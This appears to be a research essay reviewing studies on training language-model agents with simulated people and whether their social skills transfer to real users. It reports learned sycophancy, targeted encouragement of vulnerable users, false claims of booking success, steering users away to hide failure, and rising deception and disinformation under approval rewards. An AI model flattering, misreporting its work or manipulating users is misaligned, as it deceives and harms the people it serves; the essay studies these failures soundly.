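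Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has since been superseded, on 500 scenarios. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. They tested it on the Sentient Benchmark, a set of emotional-support conversations with the same kind of simulated people, and on ordinary chat, which was not part of its training. A conversation counts as a failure if the final score is below 10.

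| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark, average score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Sentient Benchmark, failures | 76% | 9% |
| Ordinary chat, average score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Ordinary chat, failures | 58% | 30% |

The model lost little of its general ability (its score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6), but its manner changed a great deal. At first it offered solutions, which mostly made the simulated people feel worse. By the end it praised them and responded to what they had left unsaid. It rarely gave advice by then, but when it did, the advice tended to help.

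Wang and colleagues also tried harsher simulated people, who accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52% and revealed less about their feelings. Training with them produced worse listeners. The model that reasoned first scored only 66.4, and a version that replied without reasoning scored 19.8, compared with 61.7 after the ordinary training. Even when tested with the harsher people, the reasoning version did better after the ordinary training, scoring 59.6 against 44.7. A likely explanation is that a beginner whom everybody rebuffs gets almost no reward for anything and can't find out what works. In a town, a developer might therefore start the learner among moderately demanding neighbours and add difficult ones later, though this experiment did not test that order.

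The main caveat is that, by default, the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the people in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but much of the gain could still come from learning what pleases DeepSeek-V3. The method's full name also slightly overstates its rewards by calling them "verifiable emotion rewards". The program records the reasons for each change of mood, but the mood can't be checked against an outside fact, as the answer to a sum can.

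### Soothing people without reading them better

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained models with simulated people who manipulate, escalate or demand unconditional validation. The audit covered 480 conversations, including some with untrained models. The best trained model scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of the trained model's conversations collapsed, and it detected 47% more hidden intentions.

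The audit also measured how well the models tracked simulated people's emotional states, separately from how much they improved them. The trained model was better than the untrained one at making them feel better, but not reliably different at tracking how they felt. S K and colleagues treat this as a finding about behaviour with one family of simulators and draw no conclusion about what the model understands internally.

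This result matters for a learner whose instincts are meant to respond to other people's feelings. The learner could earn approval with a few moves that soothe nearly every character, such as praise, without noticing whether Ruth is frightened or just tired.

A developer could make the moves less reliable by limiting how much a single compliment can achieve. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) tracks each person's anger and trust, and is prompted not to change either very much after one nice line. It can normally change a score by at most 8 points per turn, and a large improvement usually requires several good turns in a row.

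### Where approval and merit come apart

Developers want the learner to treat people well, and approval is only a stand-in for that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between the true aim and the score, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the score while making the true result worse. It also warns that a score supplied by a language model inherits that model's blind spots.

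With simulated people, the gap has two parts. Write $M$ for how well the learner really treated somebody, $A_p$ for the approval a real person would give, and $A_c$ for the character's approval, all on a scale from 0 to 10. The excess approval is

$$A_c-M=(A_p-M)+(A_c-A_p).$$

The first part would remain even if the characters were perfect copies of people, since people also approve of things they shouldn't. The second part arises because the characters are imperfect copies. The examples below use invented numbers.

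| What the learner does | Merit | Person's approval | Character's approval | Excess from rewarding approval | Excess from the character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have ordered Ruth's flour, but hasn't | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Apologises for a theft in one line | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Tells Ruth an unwelcome truth | 8 | 4 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

More realistic characters would solve most of the problem with the apology but none of the problem with the flour. Ruth is pleased because she doesn't know about that problem, and a person would be pleased for the same reason.

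### A lower bar for everyone

RLVER has a problem that its benchmark does not detect. In RLVER's standard scenarios, 24.6% of the simulated people privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns from these people to recognise and reassure only them ("targeting"), or becomes readier to reassure everybody.

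They trained the same small Qwen model in RLVER's environment and varied only the share of validation-seekers, from none to half. They gave each trained model 1,000 of the forum quarrels collected for *ELEPHANT*. Forum users had judged half of the writers to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it cleared the writer without naming any of the writer's faults, so a warm reply that pointed out the mistake did not count.

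The original model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault, and models trained without validation-seekers endorsed 34–36%. For each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population, the rate rose by 3 to 4 points, depending on which of two judge models did the labelling. Models trained with validation-seekers also endorsed more of the writers who were not at fault.

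A model might endorse more wrongdoers because it can no longer tell who is in the wrong, or because it can tell but needs less persuading. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements of this kind, separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of blameless writers whom the model endorses and $F$ the share of wrongdoers. With $z$ converting a share into its position on a bell curve, discrimination and the criterion are

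$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr].$$

A higher $d'$ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means it endorses more readily. The original model endorsed 61% of the blameless and 34% of the wrongdoers, which makes $d'$ about 0.69 and $c$ about 0.07. According to the same judge, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. Applied to the original model, those changes give endorsement rates of about 79% and 50%, so the trained model endorses more wrongdoers even though it separates the groups at least as well as before.

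Asking for honesty made little difference. Among writers who were at fault, training raised the endorsement rate by 11 points for those who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who added nothing, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A learner trained this way could recognize that Dan was wrong to keep Ruth's money and still reassure him when he asked for a frank opinion.

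Zhang and colleagues then replaced the person's emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that wasn't told what the person wanted. With this rating, the difference for writers who had asked for honesty between training with half validation-seekers and training with none fell from 17 points to 13. The conversation still included the person's reactions, which probably revealed what the person wanted. Having a neutral observer score Ruth's conversations therefore wouldn't solve the problem if the observer takes Ruth's pleasure as a sign that the conversation went well.

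The shift in the Qwen model required both a reward for approval and some people who approve of the wrong thing, since it disappeared without the validation-seekers. One of the runs with a second model, Llama 3.1, rose by 6 points even without them. Most likely, the reward creates the problem and the characters determine its size. Real populations also contain validation-seekers, but nobody knows whether they make up 5% or 40%, or how strongly they reward reassurance.

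### Flattering only those who want it

The models in that experiment endorsed everyone more readily because they had trouble telling what each person wanted. Opening messages predicted this with an accuracy of only 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When Zhang and colleagues stated each person's goal during training, the models mostly learned to fit their endorsements to that goal. They endorsed at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not those people were at fault, and endorsed wrongdoers with other goals less often than the original model did.

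Simple arithmetic shows why the two situations differ. Suppose that reassuring a wrongdoer who wants validation earns 3 points more approval than honesty does, while reassuring one who wants the truth earns 1 point less. If a fraction $w$ want validation, a learner that can't tell them apart gains $3w-(1-w)=4w-1$ points on average by reassuring everyone. This pays only if more than a quarter of them want validation. But a learner that can recognise them gains 3 points from each one, however rare they are. (The numbers are invented, and in the experiment the change was gradual, with no sudden switch.)

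Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found targeting at very low shares. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, since superseded, on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, a language model supplied their feedback, and training made the replies that earned a thumbs up more likely and those that earned a thumbs down less likely. The next round used the updated model. There were four kinds of conversation:

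- In therapy-like talks, users wanted support for a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for a booking and the booking tool failed, it learned to report success or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

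Williams and colleagues first made all the simulated users reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations, so they repeated the experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them from details in their backgrounds and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Vulnerable users' backgrounds usually included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints as long as something distinguished the two groups.

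Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying about its success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

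Targeting is easier in a town than it was in either experiment, because the learner lives with the same few dozen neighbours for years. It would soon learn that Isabella likes to hear that she is right and that Ruth prefers a straight answer. Giving people what they prefer is often just tact, but it becomes targeting when Isabella's preference determines whether the learner tells her about a mistake that will cost her money.

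Standard tests can miss both kinds of change. In the feedback experiments, scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they matched the original model's. Zhang and colleagues' models also scored normally, even though the share of people at fault whom they endorsed rose by 6 to 25 percentage points. To detect these changes, developers would need to test the learner separately on people who were right and people who were wrong, and with the particular partners it trained with.

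Publicly released models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues could use six models trained for empathy, and five of them were more likely than their original versions to endorse wrongdoers who asked for honesty. In one, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. However, these models differ from their originals in several ways. Zhang and colleagues had also predicted the effect for two particular models and found it clearly in only one.

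The four tasks differ in how much the agent's bad behavior depends on unrealistic characters. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the users in the third task were unrealistic, because those who took the harmful step always had a good experience. The therapy users are believable only as a minority of users. The booking task doesn't require unusual users. Anyone who can't see that a booking failed will be happier to hear that it went through, so training on real people's ratings would teach the agent the same lie, at least until someone discovered the failure.

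### Winning over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for the approval of a simulated audience. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people, each with their own persona, who read both versions, explained their thoughts and chose one. One training method had the model imitate the version that the majority preferred. Another, called text feedback, also had it predict the audience's thoughts.

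In their main results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to remain truthful.

The 6.3% rise in sales means that the trained model won about 56.3% of its contests with the original, where a tie would be 50%. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to rates that were often very low. The headline figures for sales and elections also combine results from different runs. The table separates these runs and gives the share of contests won and the percentage of messages that misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

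| Task, model and training | Contests won | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, imitation only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen, imitation only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

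Deceptive marketing rose by about one misleading pitch in 300. The change in Qwen's social media posts was much larger, while Llama's posts became more accurate. At least one training method increased the bad behaviour in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size varies widely.

What models learn also depends partly on how developers describe the simulated people, even when the aim of winning approval stays the same. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by demographic facts, such as age and income, instead of a biography. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%.

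El and Zou's experiment is the only one of these that checked the simulated approval against real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by the Llama model trained with text feedback and one by the original model, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers predicted this closely, choosing it 55.9% of the time.

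But the match doesn't show that people approve of deception. Under 3% of the pitches were misleading, so participants must have preferred the new ones mostly for other reasons, and agreement on average could hide a large disagreement about those few. Participants also had no way to check the claims. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A customer would find out what it was really made of when it arrived. El and Zou suggest that real customers might punish inventions like this, because they know things from outside the conversation.

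### What real people's approval would show

Developers could also use the comparison suggested earlier, in which people and characters react to the same actions, to find out how much of the problem comes from the characters. They would take replies from a model before and after this kind of training and sort them by whether they treat the other person well. Making the characters more realistic would remove part of the problem if people approve of the bad replies much less than the characters do, but it won't help if people approve of them just as much.

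Sorting the replies first is essential because overall averages can agree even when judgements of the bad replies differ. Testers should also ask people what they hoped to hear, to estimate how many want validation. If 30% of a simulated town's residents sought validation but only 10% of real people did, the slope Zhang and colleagues found implies that the learner would reassure an extra 6 to 8% of wrongdoers.

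Williams and colleagues did not train on real users, because doing so repeatedly would be very expensive and perhaps unethical in the situations they studied. Comparing reactions to a fixed set of replies avoids most of these problems, but a model trained on people's approval might discover ways of pleasing them that nobody thought to include in the set.

Some evidence suggests that approval from real people would have the same fault. People preferred the flattering model in the experiments described earlier. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead those who judge it. A learner rewarded for the approval of 25 real neighbours would probably still learn to flatter some of them.

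The timing of approval also matters. People often stop being pleased with a promise once they learn it was false, but a thumbs up at the end of a conversation is usually given before they find out. In a simulated town, developers can wait to collect approval until the character knows the outcome. Suppose a learner promises a character named Ruth on Monday that it will order flour, and then doesn't. In Concordia, ordinary code can track whether the learner placed the order, the game master can tell Ruth on Thursday that no flour has arrived, and the developers can take her score then. This would correct the reward in cases where the truth comes out, provided that Ruth minds. If the flour never arrives and she still thanks the learner for trying, the problem is again in the character.

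## Whether skills learned with simulated people carry over to real people

A learner that gets on well with simulated characters could still get on badly with real people. *Transfer* is the question of whether behaviour learned with one set of partners works with others. Testing a learner with unfamiliar characters is cheaper and faster than testing it with people. A learner that fails with new characters will probably fail with people too, but success with new characters is fairly weak evidence that it will succeed with people.

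### Meeting unfamiliar characters

The Concordia Contest, which had 25 teams in its final, tested agents in social scenes ranging from negotiation to collective action. In the resident tests, copies of a team's agent made up most of the group, with a few unfamiliar characters added. In the visitor tests, the team's agent joined a group of unfamiliar characters. A learner leaving its town is in the visitor's position, since nobody it meets shares its conventions. The agents were weakest when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

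The entrants designed scaffolding, meaning the prompts and components around a language model, without training any models. The contest could therefore measure whether a design copes with strangers, but not whether training among some characters prepares an agent for others.

To measure whether a skill carries over, developers need to test the agent with a new partner and compare it with a second agent. Suppose an agent learns to bargain with one character through reinforcement learning, then scores 7 out of 10 with that character and 4 with a new partner. The drop alone doesn't show that the skill failed to carry over, because the new partner may be harder to bargain with.

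The developers could check by testing the same two partners with an agent that has trained with neither. If that agent scores about 5 with both, the stranger is no harder than the familiar partner, and the first agent has probably learned how to get what it wants from only one kind of partner.

### One assistant, several simulated users

The best evidence about real people comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small and since superseded assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy trained with. People then tried three of the trained assistants.

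The basic role-playing simulator was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, prompted to act as a human user, be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. For the fine-tuned simulator, Suh and colleagues trained the same model on the users' side of about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models.

Before each conversation, the simulator received a short summary of what a real user had wanted. The assistant didn't see the summary, so it had to work out the user's aim from the conversation. After at most five exchanges, two other language models with access to the summary scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. One training run took roughly 100,000 conversations.

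The simulated users gave no ratings, so they affected the assistant only through what they said next, like the partners in the cooking games. The experiment is unusually relevant to a learner whose reward comes from its own drives, because it separates the effect of interacting with others from the effect of their approval.

### What people preferred

In the human test, 283 participants each worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing for at least five turns. Two unnamed assistants answered every message side by side. The participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

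The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, where 50% means no difference. The margin of error runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so about 100,000 conversations with a simulated person produced no improvement that people could detect. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator.

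Participants often described the third assistant as personal and attentive to what they had said earlier, though some found its replies too long or too literary. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with the role-player but complained that its replies were stiff and full of bullet points. They valued the untrained assistant for its short, direct replies.

A win rate of 58% is a modest improvement. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant of this size with each simulator, so the margins of error don't account for chance differences between training runs. Writing may also be a favourable case, because on a separate benchmark the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding, where a right answer depends less on how the assistant handles the user.

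### Personas, real openings and larger models

Suh and colleagues used that benchmark, WildBench, to compare more simulators than they could test with people. It contains 1,024 real conversations from WildChat. The assistant writes the next reply, and three language models not used in training grade it against a checklist. The table gives each trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one.

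| Simulated user during training | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player that invents its opening message | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player that starts from a real person's opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| The same, with a persona | 61.3% | Not tested |
| The same, with a persona and a larger, newer model (Qwen3-32B) | 63.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% | Not tested |
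| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% | Not tested |

The personas made some simulated users impatient, some careless at typing, and others prone to asking side questions the assistant couldn't answer. Adding the personas helped a little, but the difference from the same role-player without them was too small to be reliable.

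The fine-tuned simulator always began with a real opening message, whereas the role-player that people indirectly tested invented its own. On WildBench, the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator led that role-player by 13 points, and real openings alone account for about 4.5 of them. Some of the advantage that people noticed in the human study may therefore have come from realistic first messages rather than realistic reactions. This suggests that a town could easily be improved by beginning scenes with things that real people have said or done.

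Using a stronger model as the role-player did not reliably produce a better assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a person. The largest fine-tuned simulator did produce a clearly better assistant, perhaps because larger models predict real users' messages more accurately. The figures fit this explanation only loosely, since prediction improved most when the simulator grew from 7 to 14 billion parameters, while the assistant improved most when it grew from 14 to 32 billion.

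WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulators, because they learned from other conversations in the same collection. This may partly explain why the advantage shrank from 68.4% on the benchmark to 58.1% with people, who also had different tasks.

Another assistant trained on real conversations instead of with a simulator. It read each conversation up to some point, wrote the next reply and received a score for that reply alone. On WildBench it beat the untrained assistant 67.9% of the time. It also beat every assistant it was compared with that had trained with a role-player, and it matched the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator. WildBench also tests how well an assistant continues a real conversation, so the comparison favors this assistant, and no people tried it. Even so, developers who have good records of real conversations may do better to train on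 those than to add an unrealistic simulator.

### Swapping the simulated users

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The scores below, rescaled to 0–100, come from the two models that supplied the reward in training. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please. The last row shows results for a second fine-tuned simulator, which learned from later conversations with newer chatbots. No assistant trained with it.

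| Partner in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with real openings and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
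| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores highest in every row, including the rows for role-players it had not trained with. Assistants trained with role-players score nearly as high when tested with role-players, but with the second fine-tuned simulator, the best of them scores six points lower than the simulator-trained assistant. A developer who tested each assistant only with its training partner would see almost no difference between them.

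The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 20 points higher than the untrained assistant when tested with that role-player, and 12 points higher with either fine-tuned simulator. With people, it showed no measurable gain. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the role-player's unrealistic behaviour, which fits the shrinking gains. But a 12-point gain with a fairly realistic simulator it hadn't trained with should have been noticeable to people too. Perhaps the assistant had also learned to produce what the two scoring models rate highly, such as complete drafts in tidy bullet points. The other trained assistant had the same scorers and still improved with people, so the scorers can't be the whole explanation.

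The difference between partners grew as conversations went on. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the role-player that used real openings. Both assistants' scores stayed about level from turn to turn when they talked to that role-player, but declined when they talked to the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the role-player declined faster, because cooperative follow-up questions had not prepared it for a user who was still withholding information in the fourth message.

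With people, the better assistant's win rate also tended to rise in later turns, but about 90 comparisons per turn are too few to establish this. The study's design may have hidden some of the effect. Each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so an assistant that replied badly in the second turn could start the third from its rival's better answer, whereas a learner that offends Ruth has to continue from its own reply.

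### Customers who pass for human

While the fine-tuned simulator learned directly from real users, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses real conversations to choose instructions for a simulator that still role-plays. The program that writes these instructions, Persona Policies, improves through a search like the one that produced more varied Concordia personas. The search started with general traits such as terseness and frustration, but the successful versions of the program gave much more specific directions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one of the agent's questions at a time.

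Sixteen people read customer-service conversations and judged whether each customer was human. They judged the simulated customers from Persona Policies human 80.4% of the time, real customers 80.0% and ordinary simulated customers 46.5%. Across 19 features of behaviour, such as message length and how often a customer objects, the Persona Policies customers' distribution overlapped with real customers' by 79% on average, compared with 56% for the ordinary simulated customers. Readers evidently found the Persona Policies customers convincing even though about a fifth of their behaviour still didn't match that of real customers.

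The researchers then trained two versions of an agent to imitate successful customer-service conversations. One version learned only from conversations with ordinary simulated customers. The other learned from a mixture that included Persona Policies customers, with the same total amount of data. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the results were:

| | Ordinary customers only | With Persona Policies customers |
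|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The 23% improvement in success that the paper reports is relative, and the absolute rise was about seven percentage points. If the chats were split evenly between the agents, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The evidence looks stronger in the comparison of chats about the same task, where the odds of success roughly doubled. The fall in unwanted actions is perhaps more interesting, because an agent used to customers who reveal information slowly has reason to check before it cancels an order.

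With both agents, many participants were wrong about whether their task was complete. More than half thought it was, but the agents completed only about a third of the tasks. A learner rewarded for these people's satisfaction would often have been rewarded for failing.

To keep the participants close to the benchmark's tasks, a language model also followed each chat and offered them cards suggesting possible directions and ways of behaving. Participants could ignore the cards, but this help made the study a somewhat easier test of transfer than one with 36 customers who had problems of their own.

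### Nine unfamiliar partners

Phan and colleagues, who made the fine-tuned simulator MIMESIS-9B, ran the largest comparison of training partners. They used reinforcement learning to train two agents based on Qwen3-8B, one with GPT-5.5 as the user and the other with MIMESIS-9B. They then tested both agents with nine other simulated users in eight kinds of task, from planning a trip to guessing what the user has in mind. Three of the tasks were new to the agents.

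Averaged over the nine simulated users, the agent scored about 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS-9B. The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B did better with every user, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. A small simulator trained on human conversations was therefore a better training partner than a much more capable model playing a part, which agrees with what Suh and colleagues found about size. But training with GPT-5.5 still achieved most of the same improvement, so a role-playing model can be a useful training partner when the agent is tested with other simulated users.

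Persuasion was an exception. The agents practised it, yet the one trained with GPT-5.5 got worse, and its average score fell from 44 to 35 with the eight users that accepted the role. (Claude Opus 5 refused the role, so every agent scored zero with it.) The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B averaged 44, about the same as with no training. An agent can evidently practise a social skill on one character and become worse at using it on others. The Concordia agents were also weak at persuasion.

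Phan and colleagues also used a simulated companion's private thoughts to train an agent. MIMESIS-9B writes a private thought before each message. After a conversation, another model reads that thought and the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent that can see the note rates the words of the original reply, and training raises the probability of the words that the note makes more likely. This raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1. In a town, Ruth's thoughts after a quarrel could serve the same purpose, and no human neighbour could share theirs so reliably. But the thoughts are only a model's guess at what such a person would think, and the learner would absorb any errors in them.

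The reported tests of the trained agents used only simulated users. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained with the basic role-player also did much better with unfamiliar simulators, but it did no better with people. MIMESIS-9B's advantage as a training partner therefore still needs to be tested with people.

### Keeping a simulator realistic

A fine-tuned simulator is most reliable in conversations like those it was trained on. As the agent changes during training, it says things that no chatbot in those conversations said, and the simulator must extrapolate how a person would respond. This happens sooner with a more inventive agent. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator may then behave unrealistically and that the agent may learn to exploit this.

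Two remedies have been proposed. Developers could start each simulation partway through a real conversation and keep it short, so that errors have little time to build up. But the agent would then never learn to do things whose benefits come much later, such as asking a question now to avoid a mistake in ten minutes. Alternatively, developers could let people talk to the current version of the agent from time to time and retrain the simulator on those conversations. This would again require human participants, but only at intervals.

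So far these are proposals. Suh and colleagues kept their simulators fixed while the assistant trained, and so did Phan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used a simulated user that persists until the agent gets the answer right. They call their simulator calibrated, but they calibrated it once and then froze it. They compared three ways of training an agent to tutor mathematics and edit documents. The editing score measures how closely the final text matches a target.

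| Training | Mathematics, correct answers | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Logged conversations, no simulator | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

In mathematics, the calibrated simulator's lead over the prompted one is within the variation between repeated runs. In editing, the agent did worse after training with the prompted simulator than with no training. A user who accepts any draft gives an editor little reason to ask what is wrong with it. As with MIMESIS-9B, this evidence comes from simulated conversations, and the calibrated simulator had learned from a larger language model playing the user.

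### Short conversations and long acquaintance

Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a simulator's errors can matter. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect with people and with the simulator over $H$ turns, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward, positive or negative, in one turn. The error $\delta_i$ measures how differently the simulator and people would react at turn $i$. It is 0 if they react in the same proportions and 2 if their reactions never coincide. Then

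$$\bigl|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\bigr|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

Early errors count the most because every later turn builds on them. If the simulated character Ruth laughs off a theft that would have ended a real friendship, all of the learner's later experience with her comes from a friendship that would not exist with a real person.

When the error is the same $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is $\delta H(H+1)/2$. Going from 5 turns to 50 multiplies it by 85. This is a worst case, and actual errors may partly cancel out. If 5% of the simulator's reactions would have to change to match people's, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the limit is as large as any possible gap after 39 turns, which a learner living in a town would pass within a morning. From then on, the formula is consistent with anything from perfect transfer to complete failure.

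Experiments would have to fill that gap, and the existing ones are all short. Suh and colleagues' assistants trained on conversations of up to five exchanges, and the live customer-service chats lasted about 15 turns. People were finishing a piece of writing or changing an order, and they had no history with the agent and didn't expect to deal with it again. An agent could do well in all of these tests and still be a bad neighbour, for instance if it charmed strangers but never returned favours.

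These studies also could not detect most of the faults raised in earlier sections. For example, if simulated characters forget grievances overnight, an agent may learn to wait until morning instead of apologising. A test that ends the same afternoon would not reveal this habit, and neither would one in which participants only choose between two drafts, because they have no occasion to forgive anyone.

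A longer test with people need not be very expensive. Suh and colleagues paid each participant 10 dollars for a session expected to last about 40 minutes. At that rate, 100 people could each meet the same learner ten times over several weeks for about 10,000 dollars, not counting recruitment fees or people who drop out. The sessions could include small loans and shared tasks, giving each side chances to help or cheat the other. Researchers could then compare learners raised with different characters by counting how many people still lend to them at the tenth meeting.

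## Whether these findings apply to agents with built-in social instincts

The assistants in these training experiments had no social instincts and began as language models already trained on a great deal of human writing. The learner Byrnes has in mind would start out knowing almost nothing about people, but it would have drives that make some experiences with them rewarding. The results from these assistants therefore apply to it only indirectly.

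The case for raising such a learner among characters has four premises:

1. The characters present the cues that trigger the learner's social instincts.
2. They react to the learner's conduct roughly as people would.
3. The concern that the learner forms for characters extends to real people.
4. What it learns among them survives its later life.

If a developer gave each of the four premises an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. But a premise can be partly true, and a town that doesn't meet one of them might still teach the learner to follow a conversation.

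### How a drive differs from a score for approval

In RLVER, a program fed the simulated person's mood into training as the reward. Byrnes's drives would instead produce the reward inside the learner. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he distinguishes drives, rewards and desires. An innate drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and reward is the signal it sends. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is this signal, not the cheese. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. If Ruth's approval sets off the learner's drive, the learner might come to desire being honest, seeming honest, or just hearing Ruth thank it.

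Approval Reward responds to what the learner believes Ruth feels. RLVER's program calculated the score from the simulated person's private feelings, so hidden annoyance lowered it. A learner with Approval Reward would lose reward only if it noticed the annoyance, which is hard when the character is polite.

But a drive can also respond to things that haven't happened. In Byrnes's account, a thought alone can produce reward, as when somebody realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment. A learner that falsely told Ruth it had ordered her flour could feel bad on Monday night when it imagines her finding out on Thursday. A score collected at the end of the conversation has no such effect. The drive also responds most to people the learner likes and considers important, so the learner would get little reward from flattering a neighbour it hardly cares about.

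Easily pleased companions could still satisfy this drive without the learner having to behave well. Suppose the developers choose Ruth as the person the learner admires, and she thanks it whether it tells the truth, lies or does a sloppy job. These occasions have only her thanks in common, so the learner will probably come to want her thanks.

Byrnes has the same worry about learning from real people. He expects that an AGI whose values grew out of one person's approval would be happy to lie and cheat to get it. Seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because the person's immediate reaction depends on how the learner comes across. An agreeable character makes this worse, because the learner wouldn't need to seem honest to win its approval.

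He prefers that a virtue grow out of something the agent already enjoys. An AGI that innately hated confusion and loved understanding might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. The learner would then depend less on Ruth's reactions, but it would still need somebody to admire, and a character who agrees with everyone is a poor model of honesty.

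### Whether characters set off the instincts

If Ruth implied that the learner was stupid, a person in the learner's place would feel stung, but it isn't obvious how. The brain learned its concepts of Ruth and sarcasm, so the genes could not have labelled them in advance. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, because an innate circuit has to find the right learned concepts to react to.

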